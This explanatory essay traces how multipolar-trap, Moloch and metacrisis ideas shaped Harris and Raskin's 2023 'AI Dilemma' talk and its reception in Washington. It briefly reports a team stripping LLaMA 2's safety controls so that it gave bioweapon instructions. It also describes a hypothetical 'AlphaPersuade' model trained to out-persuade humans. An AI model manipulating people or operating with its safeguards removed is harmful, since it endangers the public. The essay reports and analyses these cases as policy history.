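# How metacrisis framing entered mainstream AI risk discourse in 2023

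## Multipolar traps, Moloch and the metacrisis before 2023

The metacrisis framing of AI risk is the view that artificial intelligence is dangerous largely because companies and states are racing to build it, and that this race has the same causes as ecological damage, nuclear arsenals and other threats to civilisation. In 2023 a handful of communicators brought much of this view to wide audiences. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin did so in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Their American non-profit, the Center for Humane Technology, had until then campaigned mainly about social media. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, made videos about "Moloch", a nickname for the pressure to compete in destructive ways. Long podcast interviews presented the view more fully. The word "metacrisis" often did not appear.

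The ideas had taken shape over the decade before 2023 in two groups that wrote about competition as a source of catastrophe. One was the rationalist community, a network of bloggers and researchers with a long-standing interest in advanced AI. The other was the metacrisis community, a loose network of writers, podcasters and organisations whose most prominent voice was Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent social philosopher. The two groups shared much of their vocabulary but disagreed about the solution.

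### Multipolar traps

A multipolar trap is a situation in which competitors, each acting sensibly for itself, produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Suppose a dozen fishing fleets share a bay, and the stock will hold up if each keeps to a modest catch. A captain who takes more keeps all the profit from the extra fish, while the loss of breeding stock falls on everyone. Holding back does almost nothing for the bay, because the other eleven fleets can take whatever one captain leaves. So every captain fishes hard, the stock collapses, and all of them end up poorer than under a limit they would gladly have accepted. This can happen even if no captain is greedy and all of them see the collapse coming, because none can be sure that the others will keep to the limit.

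In episode 7 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, Schmachtenberger extended the term "multipolar trap" to arms races, races to the bottom and the tragedy of the commons. In all of these, he said, one party can gain so much in the short run from something that harms everyone in the long run that the others must copy it or lose. Loggers cut trees faster than they need the timber because a rival would otherwise take it. If one country builds AI weapons, the others build them too. Rutt remarked that this was only a slight generalisation of ordinary game theory. He had a point, since economists have long studied closely related ideas under the name of coordination failure, as *Metacrisis*, an online overview of the term and its users, acknowledges.

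The term "multipolar" entered AI debates through the separate question of how many centres of power there will be once very capable AI exists. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, contrasted multipolar outcomes with a "singleton" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines a singleton as a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. In *Event*, a 2015 notice for a workshop on multipolar scenarios, Grace described them as futures in which society continues to contain many similarly influential agents.

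In that usage, "multipolar" describes who holds power, and a multipolar world might be pleasant to live in, though Bostrom had doubts. He argued that if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, one of many independent actors will sooner or later use it, by accident or on purpose. He also argued that if companies can copy digital minds, each has a reason to keep adding digital workers until the last one earns no more than it costs to run, regardless of the effect on the workers' welfare.

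The same paper describes an AI race in which, if the contest is close, a leading developer cannot pause without giving up its lead. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is working. A team that stops to do this work may let a less careful team shape the future, and a larger field is more likely to contain such a team. A developer whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one faces the same problem. An academic journal had therefore published the core of the argument by 2017, six years before millions of people heard it, and the argument did not depend on the idea of a metacrisis.

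### Moloch

The nickname comes from "Meditations on Moloch", a July 2014 essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is an Ammonite god who supposedly demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name from there to the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and then to Alexander. Ginsberg addresses Moloch as a prison, a stone of war and a thing whose blood is money. Many readers think this Moloch represents capitalism. Alexander thought that was too narrow, and read the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if almost everybody hates them. He wrote that nobody believes in the demon, but that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that it isn't one.

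One of his examples is a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone, including the rulers, obeys for fear of the others, so the arrangement can last forever even though it benefits no one. His other examples include a factory owner who would like to pay better wages but would lose to cheaper rivals, states that spend heavily on missiles because their neighbours do, and rats on an island who give up art to breed and forage. In each case, competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something else they value, and those who refuse lose out. Eventually everyone is in roughly the same relative position as before, but what they gave up is gone. He likens this to a bargain with the god Moloch, who offers power in return for what one loves most.

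Alexander thought four things keep some of these traps from closing: spare resources, physical limits (even a ruthless employer gets little work from a starved worker), the need of firms and governments to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws, customs and institutions. He worried that technology removes the first three. It uses up spare resources and loosens physical limits, and once machines can do all the work, nobody needs to keep human workers content. He did not expect coordination to grow fast enough by itself to make up for this. His solution was a benevolent singleton, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition permanently.

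*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply by Nintil, finds this view too gloomy because it appears to assume that people are wholly selfish. If they are only 95 per cent selfish, it suggests, niceness can win. The objection is strong for the fishing captains, who see one another's boats every morning and can shame or punish a cheat. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom became famous for studying communities that do manage shared resources. The objection is much weaker where cheating is easy to hide, or where a single cheat can ruin things for everybody.

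### Schmachtenberger's metacrisis

The term "metacrisis" has a separate origin. *Metacrisis* traces the idea to 1970, when the Club of Rome, later famous for its report on the limits to growth, wrote of a "meta-problem" that people could not solve piece by piece. In 2011 the economists Lane and van der Leeuw used "meta-crisis" for the common origin of the financial, energy and climate crises, which they believed was the way societies organise innovation. A 2015 anthology by philosophers and integral theorists (followers of Ken Wilber, who tries to fit psychology, culture and science into one scheme) extended the word to people's inner lives. It used "polycrisis" for a set of interacting crises in the world, and "metacrisis" for those crises together with the failures of meaning and understanding in the people who had to respond.

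Schmachtenberger turned the idea outward again, towards incentives. According to the overview, Alexander's essay probably shaped his view, and he was talking about Moloch in one of his earliest YouTube videos, in 2020. He uses "metacrisis" to claim that ecological, nuclear, technological and political dangers share underlying causes, and that nobody can solve them one at a time. He calls these causes generator functions because they keep producing new catastrophic risks. He told The Jim Rutt Show that averting one war or one climate disaster gains only a little time before another scenario takes its place.

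Schmachtenberger named three generator functions in *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*.

- **Rivalrous dynamics.** A person, company or country tries to get ahead in ways that may cost an outsider or the commons. Multipolar traps belong here.
- **The consuming of what we depend on**, or in his phrase the subsuming of our substrate. A forest grows back after a fire and a body heals, but a house or a laptop does not repair itself. People keep turning things of the self-repairing kind into things of the other kind. The podcast's summary applies the idea to human attention as well as to the biosphere.
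- **Exponential technology.** This is technology that helps to make better versions of itself, so that its power compounds.

Schmachtenberger's argument depends mainly on the link between rivalry and technology, which he explained on Rutt's programme using lions. A lion that runs slightly faster catches the slower gazelles, the quicker gazelles breed, and the next generation of lions gains little. Rivalry in nature stays roughly in balance because both sides change only as fast as their genes do. Human tools can change as fast as people have new ideas, so a trawler with a mile-long net appears long before any fish can evolve a defence. When one group invents a better weapon, its rivals copy and improve it, so power grows while the motive for using it stays the same.

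Schmachtenberger's list of generator functions is less settled than its confident tone suggests. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a page on his site Civilization Emerging, gives only two entries and treats exponential technology as part of rivalry. In the Rutt interview, he gives a different third entry, that breaking things is easier than building them and that inventing a technology takes far less thought than making sure it will do no harm. He also said there that the list could be proved complete, but that the proof would take longer than they had. Rivalry and the consumption of the natural base appear in every version, while the other entries seem provisional rather than proven.

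He argues that a civilisation that leaves the generator functions unaddressed will, in the words of Civilization Emerging, "inexorably self-terminate". In his reasoning, rivalrous games do some harm to outsiders or to the commons, and technology multiplies that harm. Because the planet is finite and nobody can uninvent the technology, either people find ways of living that do not reward winning at others' expense, which he calls anti-rivalrous, or the harm eventually exceeds what the world can absorb.

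Rutt pressed Schmachtenberger on the obvious alternative of repairing liberal democracy. He proposed getting money out of politics and putting a proper price on damage, such as a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises to $200 over fifteen years, with a tariff on countries that refuse to levy one. Schmachtenberger answered that this could not work even in principle. He argued that lawmakers have careers to think of, the firms with most to lose will fund their opponents, and multinationals can move their headquarters. He said states are also in traps with one another, because if America taxes carbon and puts tariffs on Chinese goods, Brazil or Russia can buy them instead, and no world body can coerce a country that has nuclear weapons.

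These are good reasons to expect such reforms to be hard, but they do not show that reform is impossible, and the nuclear case is evidence for both sides. By Schmachtenberger's own account, as presented by Your Undivided Attention, the post-war order of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic agreements and mutually assured destruction managed a threat to the whole species, even among bitter rivals. He replies that more countries now have the bomb, small groups can get hold of catastrophic weapons, and humanity is running into ecological limits. Whether "inexorably" is right therefore depends on whether institutions can improve as fast as the dangers grow, an empirical question that his argument from first principles cannot settle.

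As the old order fails, he sees the world drifting towards one of two bad outcomes, which he calls attractors, the term in dynamical systems for states towards which a system tends to move. The first is chaos, which follows when governments cannot restrain markets or dangerous technologies, and he sees Western regulatory failure as its early form. The second is oppression, in which control is tight enough to prevent catastrophe by force, and his model for it is Chinese digital authoritarianism. He told Rutt that he expected the authoritarian route to collapse too, because a state that controls everything cannot innovate quickly enough to keep up with a changing world.

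The third attractor is a stable future that avoids both. In the 2021 podcast, it depends on "the people", who would be well educated and equipped with humane technology after a cultural change on the scale of the Enlightenment. Schmachtenberger was more radical with Rutt. He admired the way members of a small tribe can all see what the others are doing, so that no one gains by lying or hoarding, and said he knew of no way to get the same effect in a large society that keeps private property. Rutt, a sympathetic host, called the new social system a very rough sketch, and it remained one. It is also nearly the opposite of Alexander's solution, a benevolent power above the competition, because Schmachtenberger regards any such power as half of the problem.

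### Where AI fits

AI has two roles in this scheme. Companies and armies race to obtain it, and Schmachtenberger had already included AI weapons and AI arms races among his examples of multipolar traps in the Rutt interview. AI also speeds up every other race. A firm that profits by stripping a forest or holding a teenager's attention will do so more efficiently with better AI, and its competitors will have to follow. organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* reproduces a 2023 passage in which he argues that any group that builds increasingly general AI to serve goals narrower than the flourishing of all life will end up destroying that flourishing.

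Taken literally, this goes too far, since every human group has goals narrower than that. But it does differ from much of the writing on AI safety, which focuses on systems that don't do what their makers intended. On Schmachtenberger's view, an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would still be dangerous, because the owner is caught in a multipolar trap.

### Metacrisis circles

The people who talked this way before 2023 knew one another and appeared on one another's programmes. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, worked closely with Schmachtenberger and described the metacrisis as a failure to pass on culture and competence between generations. Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who co-founded the organisation Perspectiva, wrote about its spiritual and psychological side. Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier, came to the subject through energy and began a long series of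 recorded conversations with Schmachtenberger in 2022. Podcasts were their main outlet. Schmachtenberger was a repeat guest on Future Thinkers and The Jim Rutt Show, whose guests also included Stein and Tristan Harris. A much larger general audience could hear him on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, where he said that humans were making decisions much as they did in the Stone Age while having the technology of a global civilisation.

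The Consilience Project, which Schmachtenberger and Stein co-founded, was the closest thing the network had to a house journal. Its website opened in May 2021, according to Conversational Leadership, a site that follows such ventures. Second Renaissance's *The Consilience Project*, an entry in a directory of like-minded groups, lists it as having 11 to 20 people and being active in 2021 and 2022. Its staff published essays on propaganda, public reasoning and catastrophic risk without individual bylines, so that readers would judge the content and not the writer. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* calls the metacrisis "a unified theory for making sense of the world" and says new articles no longer appear regularly. The interviews reached far more people, with the most popular drawing hundreds of thousands of views.

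### Three claims that can travel apart

Schmachtenberger usually presented all of this together, over two or three hours. It contains three claims, and a speaker with less time can present just one of them.

The claim about race structure is that AI developers are in a multipolar trap, in which each moves faster than it thinks safe because rivals may get ahead. Bostrom had argued for this without mentioning soil, attention or the fate of earlier civilisations. A person can accept it and still think that climate change and nuclear weapons are quite different problems with different solutions.

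The framing describes a *meta*crisis because it claims that separate crises share the same causes. It attributes the AI race, overfishing and arms build-ups to these shared causes. On this view, a treaty on AI alone would not be enough, because the same causes would go on to produce other crises.

The third attractor is the proposed remedy. It rules out both letting the race continue and handing control to a single government or company, and it requires changes in culture and institutions much larger than any AI law. Someone who describes the race and then calls for licensing AI laboratories has adopted only the idea of the race. Blaming Moloch for problems with both AI and the climate adds the idea that they share causes, but a person who does so may still not address the third attractor.

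## The AI Dilemma talk and where its argument came from

Tristan Harris already knew Schmachtenberger's argument when he and Aza Raskin put together the AI Dilemma talk in early 2023. When Schmachtenberger appeared on Your Undivided Attention on 25 June 2021, the episode notes called him "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris". The notes recommended listening to the unedited recording as well as the edited one because the programme looked forward to using his frames in future episodes. Harris and Schmachtenberger also invited listeners to discuss the episode with them two weeks later.

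One of those frames was that treating connected problems separately can make them worse. A campaign against elephant poaching that ignores hunger may drive poachers towards rarer animals, and fact-checking may correct falsehoods while deepening polarisation. Harris and Raskin later applied the same reasoning to the harms of social media, and then to AI.

### From social media to AI

For another year and a half, Harris worked mainly on social media, and Hagens (2022) interviewed him about it in April 2022. But his theme was widening, and that same year he gave a talk called "The Wisdom Gap". According to Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, he argued that the world's problems are getting faster and more complex while people's ability to understand and respond to them falls behind.

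Harris said in March 2026 on The Great Simplification, Hagens's podcast, that he turned to AI because of phone calls in January 2023. He said people inside the AI labs called him and Raskin to warn of a large jump in capability, meaning GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. They told the two men that the arms race between the companies was out of control, and asked them to wake up the public and the institutions in Washington. Harris said he had not been following AI closely, and asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years did not already have this under control. He compared the experience to getting a call from Robert Oppenheimer inside the Manhattan Project.

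Harris was recalling events from three years earlier, and he seems to have placed his previous interview with Hagens a year too late. But he had already told the main part of the story on stage in March 2023, when he used the Oppenheimer comparison and explained that "Oppenheimer" stood for many worried people in the industry, some of whom might be in the room. He doesn't name any of the callers in either version, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or what they said.

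Harris and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they heard into a slide presentation. They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to what Harris called their highest-level contacts, including White House and national security staff, journalists, and people they knew through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media in which both had appeared. The most widely seen version is the San Francisco talk of 9 March 2023. Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a newsletter post, describes the event as a private gathering of leading technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of large language models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days after the talk.

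On 24 March the Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast episode, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and the *New York Times* published an essay by Harris, Raskin and Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian and author of *Sapiens*. The essay called on world leaders to respond to AI at the level of the challenge it presents. In the talk, Raskin had quoted Harari's remark that AI is to the virtual and symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Laws, nations, religions and friendships all depend on language, so a machine that can produce persuasive stories can affect all of them.

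By 24 March, Lester Holt of NBC had also interviewed Harris and Raskin. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a transcript. Harris told Holt that the launch of ChatGPT had been "like firing the starting gun", because every other company then concluded that it must release its own system or lose to Microsoft. He added that "the race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness", since nobody can release products that quickly and also get them right. Holt asked whether a chief executive could realistically pause. Harris agreed that asking a single company was unrealistic and said that the companies had to come together, as governments had when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. He had thus described the essentials of a multipolar trap, including why one company cannot escape it alone, to a general television audience.

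The Center put the San Francisco video on YouTube on 5 April. A day later it released *Spotlight* (2023), a short episode on the three rules of technology that open the talk. Harris and Raskin kept giving the talk through the summer. In May they spoke at Summit At Sea, a conference on a cruise ship. Summit's *Center for Humane Technology Co-Founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin* records that session. They also presented *The A.I. Dilemma* at the Aspen Ideas Festival. In June Raskin took the talk to DWeb Camp (2023), a gathering in California for people who want a less centralised internet.

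### Three rules and two contacts

According to the Singju Post's full transcript, Harris opened the 9 March talk by saying a survey had found that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board an aeroplane if half its engineers gave it those odds. Critics soon disputed the statistic. In the talk, the speakers used it to raise the question of why anyone would board such a plane, and answered with three rules.

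1. Anyone who invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy, Raskin said, until mass-produced cameras came on to the market and the American lawyer Louis Brandeis had to work one out almost from scratch.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the competitors do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single player can stop it.

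The second and third rules amount to a multipolar trap in two sentences. They are easy to remember and can be understood without game theory, but they are bare assertions, since the speakers offered only one worked example, social media, before applying them to AI. Under the third rule, a race ends in tragedy only if nobody coordinates. This leaves more room for ordinary politics than Schmachtenberger's claim that civilisation will "inexorably" destroy itself unless it removes the underlying causes.

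Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. The systems that choose the next video on TikTok or YouTube are simple by recent standards, but they use powerful computers to work out what will keep a person scrolling. Harris granted that social media had real benefits, and that its makers had wanted to give people a voice and connect them with friends. Critics had noticed problems such as addiction, disinformation and damage to mental health. Harris attributed these to a race for attention, which the Center had long called a race to the bottom of the brain stem. Each company had to copy whatever held users longest. In his account, this shortened attention spans, increased polarisation and led to a breakdown of democracy that no engineer had intended.

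Raskin warned that anyone who took on addiction, disinformation and mental health separately would be playing whack-a-mole and would not "get to the generator functions". Schmachtenberger's technical term appears nowhere else in the talk, and Raskin did not explain it.

Harris then gave a reason to act quickly, which he called entanglement. By the time governments understood the race for attention, teenagers without a Snapchat or Instagram account had become outsiders, journalists needed Twitter to promote their work, and election campaigns ran through the same systems. Regulators could no longer change the platforms without disturbing everything that depended on them. Harris thought there was still a short time to act before the same thing happened with generative AI, the "second contact".

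### An arms race that strengthens the others

Raskin and Harris spent much of the talk arguing that AI had changed fundamentally. Raskin dated the change to the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Before then, researchers in speech, vision and robotics used different methods and textbooks, and an advance in one field did little for the others. A transformer can treat text, images, sound, computer code or brain scans as kinds of language and learn to predict the missing piece. Researchers across AI could therefore work on the same kind of system, and each improvement could spread to the whole field. Raskin and Harris called such systems "Gollems", a play on the initials of "generative large language multimodal models" and on the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore.

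Harris and Raskin gave examples of AI's abilities in quick succession. Researchers had reconstructed pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them, and had used Wi-Fi signals to locate people in a room without a camera. Raskin had pasted code from an email server into GPT and got back a working program to exploit a weakness in it. Three seconds of someone's voice were enough to imitate it, and Raskin said criminals were already calling parents in their children's voices. Other examples were abilities nobody had planned, such as answering questions in Persian after being trained to answer only in English. Harris said the models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry, and Senator Chris Murphy posted a similar claim that month.

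AI can also help to improve AI, which Raskin contrasted with nuclear weapons: "Nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI." He described one group whose model generated its own training text, picked out the parts that raised its test scores and learned from those. Another model had learned to make a quarter of the code it was given run two and a half times faster. Raskin said OpenAI had built Whisper, which turns speech into text, because the company had run short of written material on the internet and wanted the words in podcasts and YouTube videos.

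Even specialists find such progress hard to foresee. Raskin cited a 2021 forecasting contest, with $30,000 in prizes, in which professional forecasters predicted that AI would score 52 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems within four years. AI passed 50 per cent in less than a year.

Harris concluded that AI is "like an arms race to strengthen every other arms race", a phrase that could have come from Schmachtenberger. People who compete to build biological weapons, commit fraud or spread propaganda can do it better with AI, and their competitors must then catch up. But Harris and Raskin mostly discussed threats from hostile people and careless companies, and said little about the forests and fisheries that matter so much in Schmachtenberger's version. Raskin mentioned the sea once, joking that an AI taught to fish will learn biology and oceanography and then fish all the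 fish to extinction.

The companies were racing for what the speakers called intimacy. Social media firms want users' attention, but a chatbot can become a user's confidant, and the company whose chatbot does so wins. Raskin imagined a system called AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Two copies would repeatedly try to make each other say good things about a secret topic, until they were better at persuasion than any human. He said companies could build this with existing technology, but did not say that any had.

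Harris cited the speed of release as evidence that companies were already racing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Microsoft had just given Windows 11 users access to its Bing chatbot from the taskbar. Snapchat had put a chatbot at the top of its users' lists of friends because, Harris said, it would otherwise lose to companies that did. On the day of the talk, Raskin had tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with a man 18 years older, and it replied that the trip sounded like fun. This disturbing example supports the claim that Snapchat released the product too early. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a company with no rivals can also be careless.

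### What they set aside

Early in the talk, Harris said that he and Raskin had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a human across most kinds of work. Raskin explained the phrase as the fear that an AI will become smarter than people, start to improve itself, and kill everyone while granting somebody's badly worded wish. He called this "a significant and real concern" but said it was outside their subject. Later Harris repeated that they were talking about companies racing to release new systems, and he listed the "AGI apocalypse" with chatbots, bias and lost jobs among the things they were not talking about.

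The speakers had set aside the apocalypse, but their opening cited a survey question about something very like it, human extinction from an inability to control AI. Harris repeated the survey figure near the end and then said that companies were "in a for-profit race to onboard humanity onto that plane". Although a listener could reasonably think the talk was about extinction, its examples were of fraud, surveillance, manipulation and hacking. Most of these require only a machine that does what some person or company wants. In this respect the talk was close to Schmachtenberger's view that even an obedient AI can be dangerous.

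### Slower release and the question of China

Harris and Raskin looked to the nuclear age for a model of how people might respond to AI. Harris said that 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack and its effect on small-town Kansas, and that Soviet television showed it in 1987. After the American broadcast, the journalist Ted Koppel chaired a live discussion among officials, scientists and writers, including some who defended the nuclear build-up. Harris liked this as an example of a public looking at a danger together instead of leaving the decision to five people in each country's defence ministry. Raskin wanted a similar televised discussion about AI among the heads of the main labs, leading safety experts and civic figures.

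Harris credited the film with helping to create a shared understanding between the superpowers, but he gave no evidence for this beyond the order of events. He argued more broadly that the nuclear race had looked hopeless too. He said an observer in 1944 would have expected either the end of the world or a bomb in every country, but instead nine countries have nuclear weapons and governments signed treaties against testing them. He called the public release of AI "above ground testing". He admitted that AI was harder to contain, because a country needs uranium to build a bomb, while AI is more like calculus, which anyone can learn.

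The speakers' requests were modest compared with the danger they had described. They said that everyone they asked in AI safety about what would help most gave the same answer, which was to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models. They did not ask anyone to stop researching or building AI. They wanted AI companies to have to show that their products were safe, just as manufacturers must test aircraft and drugs before selling them. At the time, the public had to show that AI products were dangerous. Raskin relayed two more proposals. Companies could be required to know who their customers are before giving them access to a new model, and a company whose model leaked could have to pay for the damage, as a parent pays when a child breaks something in a shop.

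Harris expected the objection that America would then lose to China, and he offered several answers.

- Uncontrolled release weakens the country that allows it. Social media had already made American society less coherent, and reckless deployment of AI would do more of the same.
- The Chinese government was itself holding language models back from the public, because it could not be sure that they would keep quiet about Tiananmen Square.
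- Chinese developers often followed American ones closely and learned from what they released. Meta had made its LLaMA model available to researchers 13 days earlier, and within days somebody had leaked it on the internet, where anyone could use it.
- American export controls on chips were already slowing China down.

Harris concluded that the United States could slow down releases and keep its lead. "You can still do your research as fast as possible," he said.

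This answer was shrewd for an audience that included people with national security connections, and its point about leaks was fair, but it undercuts the argument that led up to it. If technology that confers power starts a race, then a powerful model inside a laboratory will start one too, whether or not the public can use it. Harris was asking companies to coordinate on releasing products while two states kept competing over the technology. The nuclear comparison has the same problem, because the 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but both countries kept building warheads.

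There are reasons to start with release. Products bring in money that pays for more research, so slowing their release might also slow research. Regulators can also see a product on sale far more easily than an experiment in progress. Harris and Raskin did not make this argument in March, and they ended the talk by saying they did not know the answers.

### Schmachtenberger's teaching and the lab insiders

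The talk resembles Schmachtenberger's argument in its structure and some of its examples, though the words "metacrisis", "Moloch" and "multipolar trap" do not appear in it. Most of the similarities are already present in the notes to the 2021 podcast.

| Idea | Schmachtenberger in 2021 | The AI Dilemma in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Rivalrous dynamics, seen in arms races and the tragedy of the commons | Technology that confers power starts a race, which ends in tragedy without coordination |
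| Underlying causes | Three generator functions behind many separate crises | "Generator functions", once, for the causes of social media's harms |
| Technology that improves itself | Exponential technology | "AI makes stronger AI", a "double exponential" |
| Damage to what people depend on | The degrading of the biosphere and of human attention | Damage to attention, childhood and democracy, with almost nothing on the biosphere |
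| Earlier success | The United Nations, Bretton Woods and mutually assured destruction | The United Nations, Bretton Woods and test-ban treaties |
| Way out | A cultural Enlightenment and new global coordination | Slower releases, legal liability, a televised discussion and new institutions across countries |

The pairing of the United Nations with Bretton Woods is the strongest evidence of Schmachtenberger's influence on the talk. Bretton Woods dealt with currencies and trade, so few people looking for an example of nuclear restraint would think of it unless they had heard his account of the post-war order. Together with the phrase "generator functions" and an earlier promise on a podcast to reuse his frames, the pairing makes that influence close to certain.

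Harris and Raskin credited people in the industry, so they may not have got the claim about an AI race from him. In the podcast notes of 24 March 2023, the Center for Humane Technology wrote of those closest to the risks inside the labs that it had "translated their concerns into a cohesive story". Harris said on stage that companies were in an arms race "not because they want to be", and that dozens of calls with safety experts had taught him what would help. According to the 2026 interview, the first caller's warning already included the race.

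A third influence was the Center's earlier work. Raskin said in the talk that *The Social Dilemma* had really been about a race no single player could stop. The film came out in 2020, before the podcast with Schmachtenberger. But nobody has established when Harris and Schmachtenberger became friends, so the film does not prove that Harris reached the idea by himself.

The evidence suggests that the talk's news and its general pattern came from different sources. The insiders provided the news that AI companies were in such a race in early 2023, along with the request to slow down releases. Schmachtenberger and the Center's years of work on social media provided the pattern into which Harris and Raskin fitted that news. In this pattern, power leads to a race, the race leads to harm, and the harms have a common cause that piecemeal reform will miss. By his own admission, Harris had no close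 knowledge of AI before the insiders called. If he had never met Schmachtenberger, he would probably still have described a race, but perhaps without claiming that it had the same structure as every other arms race.

Even this distinction may be too sharp. The insiders' words are known only through Harris, who retells them in his own vocabulary, and people who work on AI safety had often read Bostrom and other writers close to the rationalist community. Some of that community's work went directly into the talk. The YouTube version, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), attributes its extinction figure to a survey by AI Impacts, the research group of Katja Grace, who had written the 2015 workshop notice on multipolar scenarios. The follow-up episode of 6 April recommended her essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". The Center's later account of the talk, an undated page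 about its achievements titled *The AI Dilemma*, mentions industry insiders and the lessons of social media but not Schmachtenberger.

### Audience

The YouTube video had 3,390,320 views by 27 April 2024, a little over a year after it went up. The Center's undated page gives 3.6 million. If that figure was still current when the page was saved in April 2026, the video had gathered nearly all its views by April 2024. Both figures count views rather than people, and they exclude everyone who heard the podcast, attended a showing or watched on NBC. For comparison, Wozniak told the San Francisco audience that *The Social Dilemma* had reached 100 million people.

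The video's 3.4 million views are still a lot for an hour-long lecture about AI policy. In the comments, one viewer said they had been showing it to middle-school classes, and another said they planned to take the material to a corporate board. These commenters were enthusiasts, so their comments are not evidence of what a typical viewer took from the talk.

The Center for Humane Technology makes larger claims on the same page, crediting the talk with introducing concepts such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, leading to briefings for governors, and spurring safety teams inside technology companies to push harder. It names no governor, company or team. The claim about the race is too strong, because Lester Holt used the phrase "AI arms race" in his NBC narration, as something his viewers would understand, before the Center had put the talk on YouTube. Harris and Raskin did explain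 to wide audiences *why* the companies were racing and why none could stop alone.

### Contacts with officials

President Biden met Tristan Harris in San Francisco on 20 June 2023, together with Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League (Fortune, 2023). The White House was already working on AI by then. It had brought in the heads of technology companies in May, and senior officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week.

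Harris described the meeting to NPR in an interview available from KALW as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). He said he had focused on truth, trust and democracy, and that the group had not discussed specific regulations. The race argument came up when he described other conversations, with staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and elsewhere. Talk about ethics, he said, would "get bulldozed by the incentives" to release products quickly, but a company that had to pay for the harm its models did would have a reason to slow down. This was more practical than asking firms to restrain themselves, because the same law would bind all competitors. When the interviewer asked whether he personally put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, he did not give a number.

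Two executive orders on AI followed in the autumn, but there is little evidence connecting the talk to either. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first, to study the development and use of generative AI, on 6 September (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, 2023). The Center says it briefed governors, so a connection is possible, but it does not say that Newsom was among them. President Biden signed the second, a national order, on 30 October. Officials named the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, as an influence on that order. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, had watched it with Biden at Camp David. He told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by Fortune (2023), that if the president had not already been worried, he saw plenty more to worry about. It is unclear whether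 Harris's conversations with White House staff also shaped the order.

The best-documented contact is the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held on 13 September 2023. The Senate AI Working Group's official participant list includes Harris and Raskin, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Schumer said more than two-thirds of senators attended. Afterwards Harris repeated the third rule of technology almost word for word to Fox News Digital. In Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, he said that unless something reduced the race between AI companies, "it will end in tragedy", and that as soon as one company releases a new capability, the others have to release more.

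Inside the room, Harris said that for $800 and a few hours' work his team had stripped the safety controls from Meta's openly available LLaMA 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people who described the exchange anonymously to Washington Post reporters, whose account appeared in the Press Herald. When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, everyone present raised a hand, but they did not agree on what it should do. Schumer indicated that a legislative framework was at least months away. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to shift the discussion from AI that works too well to systems that are failing people now.

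The Senate AI Working Group, the bipartisan group of senators behind the forums, published its recommendations in 2024, and some resemble what Harris and Raskin had asked for. The group encouraged companies not to release systems that fall below industry standards, and asked committees to consider clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. But more than 150 people took part in the forums, and product testing and liability were familiar ideas long before the talk, so the resemblance doesn't show whose advice influenced the senators. On the race with China, the senators took the opposite position from Harris and Raskin. They warned that the Chinese Communist Party was continuing to "race ahead" on self-driving vehicles, and wanted to manage AI's energy demands so that the United States could stay competitive.

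## Liv Boeree's Moloch videos, podcast and TED talk

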